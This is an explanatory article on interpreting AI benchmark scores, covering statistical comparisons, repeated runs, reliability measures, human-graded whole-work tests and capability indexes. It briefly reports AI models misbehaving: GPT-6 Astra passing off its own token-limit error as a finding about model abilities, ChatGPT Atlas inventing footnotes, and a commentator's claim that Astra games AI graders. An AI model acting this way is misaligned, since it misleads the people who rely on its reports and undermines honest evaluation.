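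A configuration is "dominated" if another does at least as well for less money. The rest form the Pareto frontier. In the table of Astra's standard results above, only maximum effort is on the frontier. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared nine models on cancer treatment decisions, and six were dominated. GPT-5.5 cost the most to run, at $38.60, but did no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $20.68. The other two models on the frontier, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, scored 0.322 and 0.325, so close that a second run could easily move one of them off the frontier.

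The choice among configurations on the frontier depends on how much a correct answer is worth. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for $2.20 a task, and a scaffold built on Gemini 3 Pro at 54% for $30 a task. Per 100 tasks, the scaffold solved about 16 more and cost $2,780 more, or about $170 per additional solution.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, took the idea of equal cost further in June 2026, with 21 models and 16 benchmarks. They did not compare models with one another. They compared the best single model on each benchmark with an imaginary selector that knows in advance which model is most likely to solve each item. If μ_nl is the chance that model l solves item n, and there are N items, the selector's accuracy is

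(1/N) Σ_n max_l μ_nl

Suppose model A solves one item 90% of the time and another 20%, while model B solves the same items 30% and 80% of the time. Each model averages 55%, but a selector that sends each item to the model more likely to solve it averages 85%.

In the study, the selector made 54% fewer errors than the best single model at the same cost, and it could match that model's accuracy for 85% less money. The 54% is the average of the reductions on each benchmark, and the nearly saturated benchmarks raise it. Errors fell by 80% on the Python part of HumanEval, a coding test where the best model already scored 97.4%, but by only 14% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, or about 36% fewer errors.

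The paper's title refers to a larger figure, 82%. To get it, Fowler and colleagues let each model attempt every item ten times and assumed a free judge that always recognises a correct answer. The paper's detailed results give an average cost of $9.34, about 55 times the $0.17 for the best single model, although the abstract presents this as another comparison at matched cost. Fowler and colleagues believe cheaper methods could achieve the same gains.

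No real system has such a selector or judge, so these figures are upper limits and don't help a buyer choose between two models. They are still a reason to check whether the candidates fail on different items. If they do, a company might do better by using both.

### The version a user tries

These settings also explain some of the disagreement between users and benchmarks. Many people leave a model at its default effort, which lowers GPT-6 Astra's score by 24 points on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup and by 5 points on Artificial Analysis' index. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks and Fable 5.2 only for the hardest. People on a free plan may also have a smaller model or tighter limits. A user who finds a new model disappointing under these conditions may be right about the version they tried but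 wrong about the one in the announcement.

A model can also perform better in a product than on a benchmark. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had memory features in Codex that it lacked in the official ARC-AGI-3 run, where it scored 7.8%. OpenAI mentions a user who had Sol play Slay the Spire 2 in Codex, where it beat a randomised challenge even though the game came out after the model's training data ended. That user had good reason to doubt that 7.8% was a fair measure of how well Sol could learn a game.

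Before disagreeing with a published score, a user should therefore check the exact model, the effort level and the tools on both sides. This is possible only if the evaluator has published them. Epoch AI, for example, names the software framework it uses and publishes the task definitions for several of its benchmarks, so others can repeat its runs. A report should state at least:

- the exact model version, the date, and the product or host and interface used to reach it
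- the reasoning effort, and whether the same label applies to every model
- the limits on tokens, time and money, and how the evaluator scored unfinished answers and failed requests
- the scaffold and its version, the tools, and any access to the web
- what the model kept between steps, including its reasoning, and what happened when the conversation grew too long
- the full prompt and the temperature
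- the number of attempts, and whether the score is an average, the best result or the choice of a judge
- the average cost and time per task
- any settings the evaluator adjusted for one model but not the others, and the items used to choose them

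## How many questions and runs a comparison needs

Even under identical conditions, two equally good models will rarely get the same score, so an evaluator has to know how large a gap chance could produce. In a typical case, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports scores of 75.5% ± 4.7 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 73.5% ± 4.9 for Claude Opus 5.5 on APEX-Agents, a test of long assignments in banking, consulting and law. Mercor runs each of the test's 240 tasks three times, and the margins are about as wide as 95% intervals would be for a test of that size.

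The margin for the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, √(4.7² + 4.9²), or about 6.8 points. Sonnet's lead is 2 ± 6.8 points, so Opus could be almost 5 points better, or Sonnet almost 9. The table doesn't show that Sonnet is better or that the two are equal. Both probably complete between 69% and 80% of such tasks, which may be enough for a buyer to choose on price.

Requiring that the two intervals not overlap, as many people do, is too strict a test. In a newer version of the table, in Mercor's *APEX newsletter*, Gemini 4 Argon is first with 82.4% ± 4.3. Its interval overlaps Sonnet's, but its lead of 6.9 points is slightly larger than the 6.4-point margin of error for the difference.

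### Comparing the answers item by item

These calculations treat the two scores as if the models had answered different questions. Both models answered the same questions, and Miller recommends taking this into account.

Suppose two models answer the same 400 items and score 80% and 75%. Treated as separate samples, the gap has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so 5 points is 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Now the evaluator lines up the answers. Both models solved 270 items and neither solved 50. Only the first solved another 50, and only the second solved the remaining 30. If b and c are those last two counts and n is the number of items, the paired standard error is

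√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Here that is √79 / 400, or 2.2 points, and the same 5-point gap is now about 2.2 standard errors.

Pairing helps because an easy set of questions raises both scores and leaves the gap almost unchanged. The separate-samples formula treats the luck of drawing an easy set as if it could favour one model. If the two models' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 140 of the 400 questions and pairing would gain nothing. They disagree on only 80 because they tend to fail the same questions.

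A paired comparison requires item-level results, which many leaderboards leave out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on tests with right and wrong answers, the paired standard error of the gap between two models' scores is usually about as large as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For 400 items at 80%, this estimate is 2.0 points, close to the 2.2 above. By the same estimate, Sonnet's 2-point lead over Opus is still less than one standard error.

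### How many items

Before running a test, an evaluator can work out how many items it needs. Miller gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B ) / δ²

where δ is the true gap the evaluator wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. ω² measures how much the difference between the models' success rates varies from item to item, σ² is the average randomness in a model's answers to the same item, and K is the number of runs. With one run each, the whole bracket is simply the share of items on which exactly one model succeeds, minus δ². That gives these approximate numbers:

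| True gap | Models disagree on 10% of items | On 20% | On 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 270 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 1,100 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,700 | 3,000 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 | 6,900 |
| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 | 27,500 |

The 400-item example belongs in the middle column. It needed 620 items, and with 400 an evaluator would detect a true 5-point gap only about 60% of the time.

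Miller gives an example that needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. But the example assumes no randomness in the answers, which is unrealistic for a reasoning model. With one answer per question and the randomness Miller assumes elsewhere in the paper, the example needs about 3,900 questions.

More items are not always better. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI studied how well small models' rankings predict those of larger ones. They define a benchmark's signal as the spread of scores between models, and its noise as the variation in one model's score over the last steps of its training. The ratio of signal to noise predicted fairly well whether a ranking would hold (a correlation of 0.79), but neither did so alone. A set of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a better ratio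 than the full test. Half of the 20 subjects with many wrong answer keys were also among the 20 with the worst ratios, so some of the noise probably came from bad questions. This research concerns models in development, and an evaluator who picks subjects this way should use older models' scores, because using the candidates' own scores could favour one of them.

### Why forty hard problems can't rank close rivals

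The table uses an approximation that works for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that error bars based on it are unreliable below a few hundred items. Treating each disagreement as a coin toss is safer for a small test.

Suppose two models each take a test of 40 hard problems once, with each problem worth 2.5 points. If the models are equally good and disagree on five problems, meaning that only one of them solves each, the same model will solve all five 2 times in 32, or 6% of the time. With six disagreements, this happens 3% of the time. The smallest lead that can pass the usual 5% significance test is therefore six problems, or 15 points, and only if the weaker model solves nothing that the stronger one missed. If they disagree on 12 problems, the leader has to solve ten of them, which gives it a lead of eight problems, or 20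 points. Close rivals are typically one or two problems apart, which is too small a lead to pass.

Several current tests are not much larger. Mercor lists 66 tasks for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 65 for SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

Wang accepts that a single success on something like a famous open problem is convincing, because nobody expected one. Once several models solve some of the problems some of the time, the usual statistics apply, and a small set of hard problems is still a small sample even if a model can't guess the answers. Wang suggests studying how the model solved each hard problem, since a pass or fail is very little information for so much work.

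### Items that share a source

The formulas also assume that questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions from the same source, which is positive when the model does unusually well on both or unusually badly on both. The correction tripled the standard error for DROP, so its 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The standard error almost doubled for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but rose by only a tenth for RACE-H, another reading test.

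APEX-Agents has the same structure. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, professionals built 33 "worlds", each a set of files for one project, and wrote 480 tasks based on those files, about 15 per world. The current version has 240 tasks, and its published margins of error are about what 240 unrelated tasks would give. Because tasks in the same world share files, the real uncertainty may be larger. An evaluator comparing two models can apply Miller's correction to the differences between their task scores, grouping the tasks by world.

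### What repeated runs add

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, running each configuration ten times. The best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model give the same output every time, didn't remove the variation. On one task, two such runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

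Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each model, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers account only for randomness between runs, not for the chance involved in which 500 tasks are in the test.

Each extra run also helps less than the one before. Miller shows that if difficulty is spread evenly across items, doing two runs instead of one removes a third of the variance in a score, doing four removes half, and no number of runs removes more than two thirds. On a 198-item test, going from one run per model to ten lowers the smallest gap an evaluator can reliably detect from about 13 points to 7.5. Unlimited runs would only lower it to 6.6.

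Repeated runs help most when combined with pairing. Pairing removes much of the luck in the choice of questions but leaves the randomness in the answers, which averaging over runs reduces. Wang estimates that on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, a gap must typically reach 11 points to be significant with neither method, 8 with either one, and 2 to 4 with both. Evaluators should usually add more good questions first, and rerun the existing ones when they can't get any more.

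Adding questions or runs doesn't correct for a difference in test conditions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. If one model always runs with fewer resources, every rerun will repeat the error.

### False winners

If two equally good models are compared on 20 independent benchmarks, there is a 64% chance of at least one "significant" gap, because each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Rankings have the same problem, since ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 36 pairs, that raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.2, and the gap in the 400-item example would fall short of it. When *evalci* reanalysed nine models' MMLU scores with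 a correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, even though MMLU is far larger than most benchmarks.

Gemini 4 Argon's lead over Sonnet is 2.1 standard errors without pairing. Comparing all ten pairs of the five models in the newer table raises the significance threshold to 2.8 standard errors, so the lead is no longer significant. Someone who had decided in advance to compare only those two models wouldn't need the higher threshold.

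The top score on a leaderboard also tends to be too high, as does the best score among many private variants on Arena. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from a benchmark and ranking the models again. On a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 173 entries, two systems tied for first with 79.2%. Each came first in only about 30% of the draws, and the third-placed system did so in 26%. Xu and colleagues estimated that the winning score was 0.9 points too high. The record had risen 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than that.

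Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess in the winner's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest values came from tests with only 50 tasks. Halving the excess takes about four times as many tasks. To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked each winner on half of the tasks and scored it on the other half. The winner's score fell by an average of 2.38 points, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73 points. The correction accounts only for luck in which tasks are in the test, so contamination or selective reporting could inflate a score further.

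An evaluator should therefore name the main comparison and the main benchmark before seeing any results, and treat other striking gaps as ideas to test on new questions.

### Success once and success every time

Two people can judge the same average success rate very differently. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, which researchers call pass@4, is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, but its chance of succeeding all four times, called pass^4, is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

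The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved 36. But Astra solved 15 tasks in all five runs, and Opus only 9. That difference is small, but Astra was also unusually consistent on other tests. On the 507 business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), it ranked fifth on single attempts and second on succeeding in all 20 attempts. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reported that Astra had the highest share of tasks solved in all four runs, 56.3%, although Claude Fable 5.1 led on single attempts.

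The gap between the measures can be large. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but its estimated rate of solving a task every time was 17.6%. Even that estimate may be too high, because the same method gives GPT-5.2 a rate of 11.8%, when it actually solved 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%, in all 20 attempts.

Counting only the tasks a model solves on every attempt can also separate models that look alike on their best attempts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models as agents on long sequences of linked software requests. Their scores were within 7 points of one another when one success in five attempts was enough, but spread over 44 points when all five had to succeed.

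It is enough for a model to succeed at least once in several attempts if failures do little harm and someone can pick out the good result. But an agent that sends payments or changes customer records needs to succeed every time, because a failed attempt may already have done damage.

Someone making a demonstration can run a model that succeeds 80% of the time on a task four times and post the best result, which will almost always be a success. A user who gives the same model four such tasks a day will see at least one failure on 59% of days. The first person may call the model astonishing and the second unreliable, even though its success rate is the same for both.

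## Testing models on whole pieces of work

A model that solves most benchmark items on every attempt may be only modestly useful at work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) attributes this to how benchmarks are scored. Evaluators want to run benchmarks quickly and often, so they choose clean tasks with a definite end that a program can mark. The tasks also come with everything needed to do them. An employee usually has to find the right files, work out what the person asking wants, decide what to leave out, and hand over something that person will accept.

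OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from real occupations, but even these come with full instructions. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it, while AI's effect on the economy was still small. That small effect is only weak evidence that the models are less capable than their scores suggest, since companies can take years to reorganise around a tool that works. Another reason to distrust benchmark scores is that many benchmarks measure progress over older models rather than performance against people, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

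A more direct test is to give the model a whole piece of work and judge the result as if a person had submitted it.

### Epoch AI's Automation Reports

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI to do three tasks from his own job, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. Claude Code built a working web page for a complicated economic model, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all, Ho still thought rewriting it from scratch would be easier. ChatGPT Atlas copied the text of another article into the publishing site Substack but made up the footnotes. Ho finds the publishing task tedious rather than difficult, and it takes him about two hours.

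Those models are old now, and Epoch AI has since expanded the trial into the Automation Reports. According to Epoch AI, the October 2026 round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, about the same context as a new employee, and one attempt at each task without human help. Graders marked the work by hand against a rubric of the requirements Epoch AI sets for its employees. The score is the share of requirements met, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

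Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%. The models did best on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worst on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer had made a simple one.

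In November, Hong reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score nearly the same on Epoch AI's capability index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level, evidently a lower standard, at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason to have people do the grading.

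Mowshowitz offers a possible explanation for the 17-point gap. He reports that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Most benchmarks specify the task exactly, and many use an automatic grader, so neither trait would lower Astra's scores on them much. Both would lower its score on Epoch AI's tasks, because people grade the work. This explanation is one commentator's reading of users' reports, and nobody has tested it on these tasks.

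Eleven tasks are also a small sample. If the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the standard error of the average gap would be 20/√11, or about 6 points, and a 17-point lead would be clearly more than chance. If the standard deviation were 30 points, the standard error would be about 9 points, and the lead would not be statistically significant by the usual threshold.

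### Why 65% is still a failed task

If an employee had submitted any of the October leaders' work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or asked for revisions. The requirements a model misses may be the ones that matter most. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the job, or that a person could finish it in 35% of the usual time.

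Even a model that meets a very high share of requirements on average leaves many tasks incomplete. If a task has 20 independent requirements, a model with a 90% chance of meeting each one completes the task 12% of the time, and a model with a 95% chance completes it 36% of the time. A model would need to meet each requirement nearly 97% of the time to complete half of such tasks.

Other benchmarks show the same gap between partial and complete success. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from Artificial Analysis that simulate projects lasting several weeks. The model has to search through thousands of files, including emails, Slack threads and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

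The gap between average score and full completion was almost as striking on a test of 36 sales tasks from the vendor Rox. EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) reports that most leading models averaged about 85% to 91%, but the leading systems fully completed only about 30% of the work. An average of 88% would lead to a completion rate of about 30% if each task had about nine independent requirements.

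Epoch AI has dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Raising a model's score on a task from 40% to 65% may change little for an employer, while the last few points can let the employer hand the task over. Dropping solved tasks makes the average score harder to interpret. The remaining tasks are the ones models still fail, so the average understates how much of Epoch AI's work they can do and will rise more slowly than their ability.

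### Freelance projects

Epoch AI's tasks come from one small organisation with its own tastes. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers much more varied work, because most of its 240 projects came from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include architecture, animation, product design, audio production and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the input files and a finished version by a professional. The professionals reported taking 11.5 hours on the median project and 28.9 hours on average, and the median price was $200. Only ten projects are public, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

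Mazeika and colleagues decided against rubrics because a design, for example, could satisfy every requirement and still look unprofessional. Instead, three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. Each decides whether the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority verdict counts. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work passes.

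When the benchmark launched in 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Those six would have earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 for the whole set, so Manus mostly succeeded on cheaper projects. Across all the agents, 45.6% of submissions were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files, and some had more than one of these problems. A typical failure was a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

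By July 2026 the best result was 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. On 240 projects, Fable's lead over Opus is about 2.5 standard errors, while Opus's lead over GPT-5.5 is less than one. All three models have since had newer versions, so the best current score may well be higher.

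The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects better working conditions for the agents as well as better models. In July each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised its work as a demanding client would, and the first kept revising until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more.

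The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match the human pass rate on earlier models, then applied it to the two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times the human figures, though it ranked the models overall much as the humans did. A judge could wrongly pass work like one of GPT-5.5's architecture projects, which paired a malformed 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture that GPT-5.5 had made with an image generator. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice the defects, and AI agents are still weak at operating the software this requires.

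### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, is far larger than either test. The College Fix reports that it has more than 1,500 tasks and that every leading agent tested, including Fable 5, had a 0% success rate on the hardest tier.

A higher published figure for that tier may not contradict the zero, because it might include partial credit, cover different agents or use another version of the tasks. A reader needs to check all three before comparing figures. The easier tiers are more useful for choosing between agents, and the best agent in Sun and colleagues' paper still solved under half of those tasks.

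Tests of realistic work can also disagree about which model is best. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on the 206 tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, although they considered it bad at software engineering. In Epoch AI's test, the same model scored 17 points below Fable 5.2. Both results could be right, because the two tests cover different kinds of work.

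### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR, the non-profit behind the developer trial, summarises ability as a length of time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, on which the model succeeds half the time. METR runs the model on many tasks, mostly in software, and fits the same S-shaped curve as item response theory, with a task's length as its difficulty:

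P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon and β determines how quickly the chance of success, P, falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 0.7, the model succeeds on about 89% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 8-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks. Its success rate is 80% or higher only on tasks of about two hours or less. A horizon of 8 hours doesn't mean that a model can reliably do a day's work, and it doesn't measure how long the model itself takes.

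The estimate is reliable only if the test includes enough tasks on both sides of the horizon. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours and a model solves 80% of them. If β is 0.7, its horizon is about 64 hours, but if β is 1.4, it is about 32. The estimates differ because they depend on how the curve continues beyond the longest task.

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours, and warned that its tasks were nearly saturated. Models have improved a lot since then, so those tasks are too short to measure the leading models of late 2026 with any precision. Longer tasks would help. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses MirrorCode, a benchmark of long coding tasks that Epoch AI and METR developed together.

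Longer software tasks wouldn't make the horizon apply to other kinds of work. In February, Epoch AI noted that METR's horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon would be 3 to 7.5 minutes, which fits Ho's experience with the footnotes. Horizons in that domain were growing about as fast as in software, doubling about twice a year.

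The Center for AI Safety found that models did as well or slightly better on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken professionals longer. The models couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they could finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Each model had between 15 and 38 successes, spread over several groups of projects, so a modest decline with length would be hard to detect. But a sharp one should have been visible, so an employer shouldn't rely on task length to predict which office jobs a model can do.

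### What these tests cost and what they miss

Testing models on whole pieces of work takes a lot of time and money. Having three people judge each of 240 projects takes about 137 hours per model, at an average of 11.4 minutes per evaluation. Fable 5's budget alone allowed up to $36,000 for one run of the whole set. Such tests therefore have few tasks or few repeated runs, and their scores for new models may come late or not at all.

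Human grading also depends on personal judgement, and the usual statistics can make it look more consistent than it is. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. But two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the work would agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The figure therefore doesn't show that the study's evaluators agreed on which work deserved to pass. Mazeika and colleagues audited every success, and they expect agreement to fall as AI's work gets more complex. When evaluators chose the better of two AI submissions, or called them equal, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance.

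The employer's standard also affects the result. Epoch AI may reject a chart that another company would publish, and a freelancer's client might accept work that fails when compared with the professional's version. Neither score measures how often a second qualified person would pass. An evaluator can find out by having such a person do a few of the tasks and mixing their work in with the models' before grading. If the second person often fails too, the standard is stricter than what people normally achieve.

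All-or-nothing scoring can hide progress. At the launch of the Remote Labor Index, Manus passed only six projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro only two, too few to compare them well. Evaluators also judged which of two submissions was closer to acceptable, and these comparisons gave Manus an Elo rating of 509 and Gemini 411. By the usual Elo formula, Manus would win about 64% of comparisons with Gemini. Both ratings were far below the 1,000 set for the professionals.

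For some work, the size of the result is a better measure than pass or fail. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a method for training models that would match one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. That figure is more informative than the zero a pass-or-fail test would have given, though it comes from a single research problem.

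Work that fails the standard can also save time. If checking a draft takes c hours, a share q of drafts need no changes and repairing each of the others takes r hours, the average time per task is

c + (1 − q)r

Suppose a job takes a person 8 hours, checking the AI's draft takes 1 hour and only 20% of drafts are acceptable. If repairing an unacceptable draft takes 4 hours, the average is 4.2 hours, so a model that fails 80% of the time cuts the work almost in half. If the person has to start again, as Ho did with his article, the average is 7.4 hours and the model saves little time. Pass rates and rubric scores don't include repair time, so an employer has to measure it. Timing the work is preferable to asking people for estimates, since the developers in METR's trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

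## Choosing a set of tests, with a worked example

After vetting individual tests, an evaluator still has to decide which ones to run together and how to combine the results. The easy option is to look up a capability index, such as Epoch AI's or Artificial Analysis's. An index is good for drawing up a shortlist of models but less useful for checking a specific claim, because someone else chose the tests and their weights.

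### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch AI's index. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is a slope. This is the S-shaped curve of item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it.

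The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model A took only the easy one and scored 73%, which puts its ability 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty. Model B took only the hard one and scored 50%, which puts its ability equal to that benchmark's difficulty. Model C scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one, which puts its ability 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 3 units harder than the easy one, and B is 2 units more able than A.

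Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. They set the difficulty of one old benchmark to zero, but the published index uses another scale.

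On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. It also predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks, accounting for 85% of the variation, against a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. It covers a much wider range of ability than any one test. For example, the first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, although the second was far better.

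The drawback is that each model gets only one ability score. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it fails in places in their own data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. These strengths and weaknesses also change. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that Claude's weakness in mathematics had almost disappeared in two recent models.

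The index's estimates are also least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few models have scored well on them, so most of the data lie on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

### Artificial Analysis' weighted average

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method. It runs each model on the same tests and takes a weighted average of the scores, so it has no gaps to fill with estimates. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index, released on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), has nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score.

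The weights have little to do with how much evidence each test provides. Artificial Analysis gives 15% to Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks, and 10% to HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions. Three tests with 176 tasks between them make up 35% of the index. If every task were pass or fail, a leading model's score would have a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, given the sizes of the tests. When version 5 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, a gap too small to show which was better.

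The average also hid large differences. Astra beat Opus by 72% to 61% on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, while Opus scored higher on coding. No model led more than three of the nine tests, and six models led at least one.

Changing the tests can reverse the ranking of models that haven't changed. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra scored 61 and Claude Fable 5.1 was 5 points ahead. The next day, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond as saturated and added two tests of professional work. Version 5 then cut three more tests, added two, replaced or revised others, and raised the share based on private questions or answers to 60%. Astra's score fell to 57, but Fable dropped out of the top three, so it scored at most 55. The lead of the best closed model over the best open one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12.

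The new tests are probably better, since they are harder and developers can't train on most of them. But scores from different versions aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis has started a separate Progress Index for following models over time.

### Why indexes disagree

In September, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 above Astra, while Epoch AI ranked Astra higher. The rankings differed because the two indexes used different tests and combined them differently, not because either had made a mistake. Epoch AI also mixes its own results with scores from outside leaderboards, which often use a different scaffold for each model.

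Epoch AI's scores also change. Lee gave Fable 5.1 a score of 164 and Astra 166, but by 23 October, Epoch AI listed them at 166 and 169. One possible reason is new data. The method estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together, so a new result for one model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and with it the estimated ability of every model that took the benchmark. Another possible reason is the change of method described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), which was meant to improve estimates of uncertainty. Epoch AI hasn't confirmed either explanation. Fable's 2-point gain was as large as the lead that had put Astra first, so anyone comparing two models on the index should take both scores from the same day.

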